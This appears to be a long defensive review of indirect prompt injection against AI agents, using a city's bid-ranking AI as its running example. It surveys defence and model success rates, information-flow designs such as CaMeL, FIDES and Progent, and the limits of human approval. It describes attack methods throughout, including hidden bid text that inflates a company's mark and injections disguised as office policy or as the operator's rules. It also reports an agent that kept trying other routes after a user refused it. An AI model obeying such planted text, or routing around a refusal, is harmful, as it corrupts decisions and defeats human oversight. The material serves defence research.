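| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify inputs | Above 90 per cent |
| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | 71 per cent |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a hidden key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76 per cent, or 95 per cent with full knowledge of the defence |

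These defences looked much stronger before the attackers adapted. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign.

The automated attacks revised their texts in rounds, much as *AutoDojo* does. In one version, a language model rewrote the texts that had scored best. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on the scores.

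The texts that succeeded differed from one defence to another. Against prompt sandwiching, one text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's. Repeating the user's request doesn't help there, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Against StruQ, the text imitated the operator's rules. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers read like routine office policy, so a classifier that flagged them would also flag honest documents. The attack on MELON told the model to behave normally if someone had only asked for a summary.

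The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who beat the defences in every scenario. On a selected subset, the participants together succeeded in all cases, compared with 69 per cent for the search program. Kurakin and colleagues later found that this ranking reversed with the newest models of 2026. The competition figure is for the whole group, so it doesn't show how often one person would succeed.

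The percentages in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. The attackers also had advantages that a bidder would lack. Against the classifiers, for example, they could see the confidence score after each attempt, so they knew whether they were getting closer. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their tests used general tasks, but other researchers have tried some of the same defences on municipal files.

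### Figures for current models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results for Opus 5, which come from a set of attacks by Gray Swan, the company behind the three-week competition described earlier. OpenAI also used a Gray Swan set for GPT-6 Astra.

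| Model | Results from | One attempt | Up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | | 2.6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | | 5.9 per cent |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Anthropic | | 16.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | | 20.0 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | | 8.5 per cent |
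| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | | 27.0 per cent |

Readers can compare models within each company's results, but not directly across the two companies' results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent in one set and 27.0 per cent in the other, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. OpenAI used 1,810 selected attacks and tested Astra with its safeguards on.

Sol appears in both companies' results, so it still allows a rough comparison between Astra and Opus 5. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's results, and Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, although testing both under the same conditions could show otherwise.

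Attacks succeeded much less often in OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection. The success rate was 0.21 per cent against Astra, down from 3.77 per cent against its predecessor. These rates are averages over single attempts by GPT-Red, so they aren't comparable with the 15-attempt figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such rates are not the probability of a breach in real use.

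A model can also resist injection well in one setting and poorly in another. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Attacks on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them.

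Anthropic's browser results have since improved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. But the city can learn little about a system that ranks bids from tests of a browser agent.

The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. If so, Carbon resists most published tests but is not immune. The claim does not include an attack success rate that the city could compare with those for Opus 5 or Astra.

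### What repeated attempts add

The rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, rose from 4.7 per cent after one attempt to 63.0 per cent after a hundred, as noted earlier. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The reported figures are lower, especially after a hundred attempts.

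Differences between the cases can explain this. Suppose that in 63 per cent of cases each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success, and that in the other 37 per cent the attack never works. The average for one attempt is still 4.7 per cent, but the later figures change:

| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every case | Two kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 per cent | 4.7 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
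| 10 | 33.6 per cent | 38.2 per cent | 34.1 per cent |
| 100 | 63.0 per cent | 99.2 per cent | 63.0 per cent |

The two-group model fits closely but may still be wrong. Attacks might succeed in some of the resistant cases after a thousand attempts. The attempts may also not be independent. An attacker who keeps rewording a failed idea gains little from each new try, while one who learns from failure would push the later figures up.

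Sources disagree about which test produced these numbers. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to coding environments, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark that included rival models. Anthropic's system card for the model has separate sections for Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark and for coding, so the attribution to coding may be a mistake, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

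A planted text can also have several chances to succeed within a single task, because it stays in the context. When Wen and colleagues tested an undefended agent on four-step tasks, injections in the first tool result succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.4 per cent in the second, 5.9 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. An early injection also leaves the agent more steps to carry it out. In the tender, an instruction in the first bid the system reads may therefore be more dangerous than the same instruction in the last.

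### When more training attacks give less protection

Developers harden a model by collecting attacks that work on it and training it to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that collecting more attacks may not make the model more resistant.

The researchers used two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small open models. PISmith looked better. Against Qwen3-4B, it succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39 per cent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained each model on each tool's collection of attacks in two ways. In the first, the model copied recorded actions, as in StruQ. In the second, it tried the task itself and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task and ignored the attacker's.

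They tested the results with three kinds of attack that the models had not met in training. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked:

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 |

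The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the first row. The 40 tasks were also already known to be vulnerable to simple attacks. The study is good evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but not that it usually gives a weaker one.

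He and colleagues think the likely cause is that attack tools repeat themselves. A tool is rewarded for successful attacks, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to use that trick on every task. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer could score well on variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

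The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, adds a reward for new tricks:

coverage reward = success × (1 − E)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. E runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the tricks already in the collection explain the new attack. A reworded old trick has an E close to 1, so it earns almost nothing. A language model helps to calculate E, and the researchers haven't checked its judgements against human ones.

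Models trained with PIPETTE resisted nearly all fixed attacks. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 tasks. The attackers used a small model, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

Hardening can also make a model less useful. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 40.2 per cent of ordinary tasks before training and about 16 per cent after learning to copy recorded actions. Its low attack rates in the table may therefore partly reflect how little it gets done. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, completed slightly more ordinary tasks after PIPETTE training than before.

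The number of attacks a developer trained its model against is therefore weak evidence that the model is protected. The city could instead ask how many different tricks those attacks used and how the model performed against an attacker who had no part in its training.

### What a lower rate is worth

Narisetty and colleagues argue that training and filtering cannot guarantee that a model will refuse an injected instruction, because the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. They quote OpenAI's view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". PYMNTS describes an adaptive attacker who succeeds even 1 per cent of the time as a meaningful risk.

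Others emphasise that attacks have become much harder to carry out. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who works on Claude at Anthropic, as saying that Opus 5's resistance to injection excites him more than any of its other test scores. Narisetty and colleagues agree that training and filtering are worth having as one layer of protection.

The value of a lower success rate depends on the attacker. Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications a year and 100 of them contain an injection that the applicant copied from the web. If 5 per cent of these work, the city makes five wrong decisions a year. If 0.2 per cent work, it makes about one every five years. A more resistant model would prevent nearly all of the harm from such applicants.

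A bidder for a €50 million contract has reason to try much harder. With his own copy of the set-up, he can test hundreds of texts and submit only one that works. The city would see a single attempt, but that attempt could be far more likely to succeed than the published rate for one attempt suggests. A more resistant model would mainly make a working text harder to find, so the city would also need checks outside the model to limit what the text could do.

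## Enforcing limits outside the model

A city that can't be sure its model will ignore injected instructions can limit their effect by putting an ordinary program between the model and everything the model could change. The model proposes an action, and the program carries it out or blocks it under fixed rules. A bidder's text may mislead the model, but its wording doesn't affect the check because the program doesn't interpret the text.

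### Biba's rule

The idea behind most of these designs dates from 1977, when Kenneth Biba described how a computer system could keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Every process and every piece of data has an integrity level, which records how far the system trusts it. Narisetty and colleagues explain that Biba's model has two parts. A process that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and a process can't write to anything above its level. Applied to an agent, this becomes

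level after reading = min(level before reading, level of the data)

action allowed only if level of the agent ≥ level the action requires

The city's AI starts at the procurement officer's trust level. When it opens a bid, it drops to the bidder's level and can no longer send an award letter or edit the list of approved suppliers. This rule treats every bid as if it contained an injection, so nobody has to detect one. A result can regain the higher level only if an authorised person endorses it or it passes an authorised check.

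A reference monitor is a program outside the model that checks every action against fixed rules before it takes effect. James Anderson set out three conditions for one in 1972: every action must pass through it, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. A language model is too large for people to verify, and text it reads can change its behaviour. In a 1975 paper, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, which says that each program should have only the permissions its task requires.

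Biba's rule is too strict for a single-model agent. If the agent read an outsider's message early in a task, it could not do anything important after that. The newer designs keep the rule but try to avoid this result.

### One model plans, another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an early version of the split between privileged and quarantined agents that Jacob and colleagues refined. The privileged model, or planner, has the tools, and the quarantined model, or reader, reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program stores each piece of untrusted text under a name and gives the planner only the name.

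Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of three e-mails sent to a colleague:

1. The planner requests the e-mails. The program stores them as "emails" and tells the planner that they have arrived.
2. The planner asks the reader to summarise "emails". The program stores the result as "summary".
3. The planner tells the program to send "summary" to the colleague.

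If one e-mail contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, only the reader processes it, and the reader can't send anything. The planner took the recipient from the user's request, and it keeps its integrity level because it has read nothing below that level. The e-mail can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the reader return an empty one.

The basic design also lets an injection change the values used in an action. Suppose the officer asks the system to send a confidential form to the address in a company's covering letter. An injection could make the reader return a different address, and the planner would send the form there without seeing the address. To prevent this, the program has to track where each value came from.

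### CaMeL and the tender

In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, the planner writes the actions as code in a restricted version of Python, according to TechSpot. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the code and tracks the origin of every value. It can block a sensitive action that uses an untrusted value, or ask the user to confirm it. CaMeL also records who may read each value. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) describes the models as untrusted components of the system.

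Suppose the officer asks the city's AI to give each bid up to 60 marks for price and up to 40 for method, exclude any company below the minimum turnover, and save the ranking in her drafts folder. A system built like CaMeL could work as follows:

1. The planner sees the request and the list of tools, and writes the program before anyone has opened a bid.
2. The interpreter fetches the bids from the upload portal. It labels each with the bidder's name and the staff who may read it.
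3. The interpreter gives the reader one bid at a time. The reader returns the price and a mark for the method, and both values keep the bid's label.
4. The interpreter takes each company's turnover from its signed accounts and removes any company below the minimum.
5. Ordinary arithmetic converts the prices to marks, adds the totals and sorts them. The ranking carries the labels of all the bids that went into it.
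6. The interpreter checks the final action. The officer chose the folder, and everyone with access to it may read the bids, so the interpreter saves the ranking.

Now suppose company C has hidden an instruction to e-mail its rivals' prices to an outside address. The instruction reaches the reader, but the reader has no e-mail tool and the program contains no step that sends e-mail. An instruction to mark down company A would also fail, because the reader never has both bids in its context together. An ordinary agent that reads all five bids at once has neither protection. Even with both protections, a hidden instruction could raise the mark for C's own method in step 3, and the later steps would run correctly on the false mark.

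The planner also has to anticipate what the bids will look like. If one company splits its price into three parts, the planner can't read the bid and adjust the program. The city would also need to rebuild its agent around the interpreter, since CaMeL can't simply be added to an existing agent.

Narisetty and colleagues cite the CaMeL paper's result on AgentDojo, where CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL's strict version with a different model and found that it reduced the agent's usefulness far more.

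Origin checks can also reject legitimate requests. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) wrote a simplified CaMeL-style check that accepted a recipient or web address only if it appeared word for word in the user's request. The check blocked all 50 attacks in one test but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, because the users had written something like "my manager" instead of an address. Ameur and colleagues don't present this as a measurement of CaMeL itself.

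In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design and said there had been "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution in two and a half years.

### FIDES and labels that spread

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also has a planner and a reader. Its planner chooses one step at a time, so it can respond to some of what it finds. Every piece of data carries a label with two parts: whether the system trusts the data, and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and

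readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

The symbol ∩ means the people in both groups. If the officer, an engineer and a lawyer may read bid A, but only the officer and the engineer may read bid B, only those two may read a comparison of the bids.

Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks these labels. It allows an important action only if the request for it came from trusted data, and it sends information only to people who are allowed to read it. An operator can loosen the rule for some parts of an action, for example by requiring that a message's recipient come from trusted data but letting the body include text from a web search.

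FIDES hides data from the planner only if seeing it would lower the planner's level. In the tender, the planner could see when the portal received a bid, but it would see only a name in place of the bidder's text. If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can request a restricted answer from the reader, such as "yes" or "no", as in Jacob and colleagues' design. The label records this restriction. The operator may then let a yes-or-no answer influence an action, because an attacker who controls the answer controls only one bit of information.

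Costa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to measure how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed when there was no attack:

| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0 per cent | 37.0 per cent | 59.0 per cent |
| Travel agency | 70.0 per cent | 73.0 per cent | 41.0 per cent |
| Bank | 98.8 per cent | 37.5 per cent | 52.5 per cent |
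| Slack | 93.3 per cent | 20.0 per cent | 47.6 per cent |

The middle column shows how Biba's rule reduces task completion when one model does everything. FIDES recovers some of the loss in every setting except the travel agency, where the rules still allowed many actions after the agent had read untrusted text. GPT-4o also often misused the names that stood in for hidden data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

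The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without label checks, and none against any of the designs with the checks. However, they had given an "untrusted" label to every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the test doesn't show what happens when a label is wrong.

### Progent and rules for each tool call

Progent doesn't separate planning from reading. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and check each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and the values that the agent may pass to it. For the tender, the rules might be:

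| Tool | When the agent may use it |
|---|---|
| Read a file | The file is in this tender's folder |
| Look up a company | The registration number belongs to one of the five bidders |
| Save a document | The destination is the officer's drafts folder |
| Any other tool | Never |

If a bid leads the agent to try to e-mail a rival's price, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it. It returns an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task, so the agent can continue. A city could add Progent to an existing agent with few changes.

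Writing such rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. This creates a new risk, because the model that proposes the changes reads outsiders' text. *Progent* therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything that another set doesn't. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set under the proposed rules, the change takes effect automatically only if

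A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules requires approval unless every call the new rules allow was already allowed under the old ones. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6 per cent of the proposed changes needed approval.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent and kept the agent about as useful as before. On a second benchmark, it reduced the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Both tests approved every change to the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion of them, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When the initial rules were left unchanged, the rate was 2.5 per cent.

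*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could still lead the model to relax the rules. The solver can detect such a change but can't determine whether it is legitimate, so the protection depends on who approves the change.

### Retests of Progent

In later tests, Progent consistently blocked most ordinary injections, although forged data got past it more often. In several of these tests, it also blocked much more legitimate work than its developers reported.

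| Test | Attack success without and with Progent | Tasks completed without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 39.9 and 1.0 per cent | Little change |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 and 4.2 per cent | 45.2 and 27.1 per cent |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | | 46.7 and 6.7 per cent |

Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that develops security tools for agents. They ran a small open model three times on a selection of AgentDojo tasks. Under attack, Progent did not reduce the share of banking tasks the model completed, but it reduced the share of Slack tasks completed from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

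They then wrote an attack specifically for Progent, which tried to make the rule-writing model allow the harmful action by presenting it as a routine step the user had already authorised. It succeeded in only 2.6 per cent of cases, less often than the ordinary attack. The gentler wording may have been less effective on the agent, so this is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a capable attacker. No attacks succeeded in the office suite even without Progent, so only the other two workplaces could show a difference.

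Ma and colleagues found the large loss of usefulness on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to discover its next step from what it reads. A rule-writing model that sees only the user's request can't foresee such steps. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports the same problem for most of the defences it tested with GPT-4o. Their attack success rates were very low partly because they blocked so much legitimate work.

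In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) tested Progent in 12 combinations of model and workplace, and at least one attack succeeded in 11 of them. They were comparing Progent with their own system, against which no attack succeeded. The 11 includes any combination with even one successful attack, so the average success rate against Progent could still be low.

Long sessions cause a different failure. When a conversation becomes too long for the context, many agents have a model summarise the earlier part, and some insert the summary as a message from the user. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens if Progent writes new rules for each request after such a summary. In one test, the user had named the account for the rent, an attacker's notice gave a different account, and the user later asked the agent to pay. The new rules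 allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases, while rules based on the user's own words never allowed it.

Progent's own software avoids this problem by writing the rules once per session. But with rules fixed at the first request, the agent completed only 12 per cent of later tasks, compared with 68 per cent when it got new rules each time. Fei and colleagues instead save the user's messages in a form nobody can alter and give only those to the rule-writing model. With this change, no attack succeeded in 40 test sessions. A tender can run for weeks, so the city would need a similar safeguard to ensure that a bidder's sentence isn't mistaken for the officer's request.

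### Keeping three powers apart

A simpler safeguard is to avoid giving one agent everything an attacker needs. The usual advice is that an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to act on or communicate with the outside world. Under one version, the "Agents Rule of Two", an agent may have any two of the three, but needs further safeguards to have all of them. The name comes from a paper that Willison covered in *Prompt injection* in November 2025.

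If the city's AI searched the web after opening the bids, it would have untrusted text and confidential prices from the bids, and a way to send information to outsiders through its searches. The city could instead have one agent research the companies without access to the bids, and another rank the bids without access to the web or e-mail. An injection in a bid could then not make the AI send a rival's price to anyone outside.

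This arrangement is less flexible. If a bid mentions an unfamiliar building method, the second agent can't look it up. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations whose designs also sacrifice flexibility by deliberately preventing an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

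### Leaks through permitted actions

A system can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose the officer asks for a reference check on any bidder whose price is more than 10 per cent below the next lowest. The AI visits the web page that company C lists for its references. The request for the page contains no price, but C can see the visit in its server log and work out that it has the lowest bid by a wide margin.

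Security researchers call this a side channel. Labels on data usually miss it because the secret affects which action the system takes, not what the action contains. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker provoked. FIDES also stops only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule, but it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the system had read anything secret.

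That rule would make most office agents useless, but a tender has a fixed order of work. The city could finish its web research on all five companies before it opened any bid. It would have to run the same checks on every company, including those whose prices later proved unremarkable.

### Tasks that untrusted text has to steer

The designs work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do, but sometimes that has to depend on an outsider's text. If a user asks an agent to add any meeting requests in her inbox to her calendar, the agent can't know whether to create an entry until it has read the e-mails.

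Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by this difference. In 5 per cent of the office tasks, 10 per cent of the travel tasks, and over 40 per cent of the bank and Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent found. Many of the bank tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so FIDES blocked them as intended.

Limiting the reader to a yes-or-no answer solves some of these cases. The planner can have the reader check whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, and create a calendar entry only if the answer is yes. An attacker can then cause an unwanted entry, but not a payment. This works when the worst permitted result is minor.

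Otherwise a person has to approve the action, and security then depends on that person's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has systematically worked out which of them a system can carry out securely.

An attacker can also misuse an action that the rules allow. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that converts an organisation's written policies into rules for tool calls. In its bank tests, injections still redirected payments to the user's other existing payees. In one travel test, the agent sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid.

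### When the product is a judgement

All these systems check actions, but a dishonest bidder gains most from a better mark. The AI is supposed to give marks, so giving a better one is not a forbidden action.

Shi and colleagues exclude from the scope of their defense attacks that make an agent prefer the attacker's product among valid options, as well as attacks on the text an agent writes. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers also say the system doesn't try to prevent misleading text. Ma and colleagues and Lim and colleagues limit their guarantees in similar ways, although *SPILLWAY* also removes some injected recommendations from answers.

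Test results confirm the boundary. The system that Ameur and colleagues built blocked all 134 attacks on values such as recipients and file locations, but let through 24 of 32 attacks on the content of messages, files and calendar entries. Their benchmark is artificial, and the overall attack success rate depends on how many content attacks they included, but the contrast between the two groups is still informative because the same system handled both.

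A reported success rate of zero can also leave out attacks that change only text. When Costa and colleagues reviewed AgentDojo's results by hand, they discounted some successes because the attack had changed only text, not the agent's actions. *NOMOS* reports both AgentDojo's success rate and the rate of harmful actions carried out. In the Slack tests, one model had an attack success rate of 10.5 per cent by AgentDojo's measure even with the rules in force, but none of those attacks carried out a harmful action. AgentDojo had counted attempts that the rules blocked and attacks whose goal required only text. The zero is the more useful figure for a payment agent, but for the tender, an attack that changes only text may be the one that matters.

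Return to the six steps of the ranking, and suppose that the marks without an attack would be:

| Company | Price (out of 60) | Method (out of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 32 | 82 |
| C | 54 | 20 | 74 |

A hidden instruction in C's bid makes the reader give C's method 30 marks instead of 20. This raises C's total to 84, and C wins. The instruction never reaches the planner, every label is correct, the arithmetic is right, and the interpreter saves the ranking where the officer asked for it.

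A stricter rule that kept the interpreter from using any untrusted value in the ranking would block every ranking, because every price and method comes from a bid. Restricting the reader to short answers doesn't help either. A one-bit answer is safe in a calendar because little depends on it, but a full ranking of five bidders takes only about seven bits, since there are 120 possible orders, and if only two companies are close, a single bit decides the contract.

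The checks still protect much of the process. An injection can't change the weights, the arithmetic or the official turnover figures. Reading each bid separately stops C from lowering A's marks, although the reader can't compare the two methods directly. The officer can also check each price against the bid. The mark for C's own method remains exposed, and an injection could add at most 20 marks to the 20 it deserved. The city could reduce that exposure by giving the method fewer marks, but it would then choose its builder mainly on price.

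## Human review of what the system proposes

An injection that raises company C's mark for its method doesn't break any rule that a program can enforce, so the procurement officer has to stop it. She can review the AI's work at three points, and an injection can get past her at any of them. Before the AI takes an action, such as e-mailing the bidders, she can approve or refuse it. When the AI extracts a figure from a bid, she can endorse the figure for use in the ranking. At the end, she decides who wins, usually from the AI's marks and summary.

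### Approving a single action

Many agents ask for approval before they do something important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such requests in 15 production systems. A request usually describes only the next step, but an attack may have begun several steps earlier.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains what she wanted to keep private. Similarly, in the tender, the officer might approve an invitation to a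 bidders' meeting without knowing that the attachment includes rivals' prices.

Technical requests can be even less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 31 reports, the user saw a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

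### Approval fatigue

People who approve request after request tend to stop reading them closely, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. These rates don't prove inattention, since most requests are probably harmless and the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

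In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary request. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published this result to promote an automatic check that replaces most permission requests. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an officer with a real tender. But an attacker would try to make the command look routine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

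Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond what she had requested. No attacker was involved. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of those seven actions.

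Another group first set rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because these participants saw only the actions covered by their own "ask" rules, and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. Even so, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. If the city never wants its AI to contact bidders during the evaluation, a "never" rule is safer than relying on the officer to refuse each time.

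Refusing a request may not be enough either. A software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If the officer refuses to let the AI e-mail a file to a bidder, the refusal should also cover uploading the file somewhere the bidder can read it.

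### Endorsing a figure

Endorsing a figure is a smaller task than approving an action with a long history, but the officer can still check it against the wrong source. Suppose company C's signed accounts show a turnover of €8 million, but C claims €12 million in an annex to its bid. The AI reports €12 million and cites the annex. The officer opens the annex, finds the same figure and endorses it. She has confirmed that the AI copied C's claim correctly, but she hasn't checked the claim against the signed accounts.

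*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed a similar failure among 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects far more often on some than on others. An officer who checks the wrong document could be just as confident, although the defects in the study were not attacks.

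Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, propose an automatic check for this problem but have not tested it. A program would compare every number in the AI's summary with the official record and reject any that conflict. In the example, it would reject the €12 million before the officer saw it. It could not check the price or the proposed method, which appear only in the bid.

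An endorsement should also cover only what the officer checked. If she endorses C's price, the system should record the amount, the page it came from and the purpose for which she accepted it. The rest of that page should remain untrusted. If C submits a corrected bid, the endorsement should lapse.

### Deciding from a summary

When the officer uses the AI's summary to choose the winner, the attacker may already have influenced everything she reads. Omissions are harder for her to catch than false statements because there is nothing in the summary to check. If the summary leaves out C's admission that it has never built a hospital, she will find out only by reading the bid.

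In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their AI agent. They gave each of 303 participants three realistic tasks, each containing an attack. In one, hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual, or were unsure |
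|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6 per cent |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0 per cent |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0 per cent |

Even fewer could explain what had happened (2.7 per cent with the notice and 17.2 per cent with the alert). The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall. The alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real system would have to recognise the attack before it could show the alert.

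Alerts worked best when people could easily check the output. They raised the share who noticed something from 6.3 to 40 per cent when the task was writing a cover letter, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent when it was comparing travel options. Checking the ranking of five long bids is probably closer to the travel task. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings had made them trust the system more.

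### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. Cisneros-González and colleagues cite reviews by Goddard and colleagues (2012) and by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that document it in several kinds of decision support. The reviews associate it with heavy mental workloads and with results that are complicated to verify, both of which are likely in a large tender.

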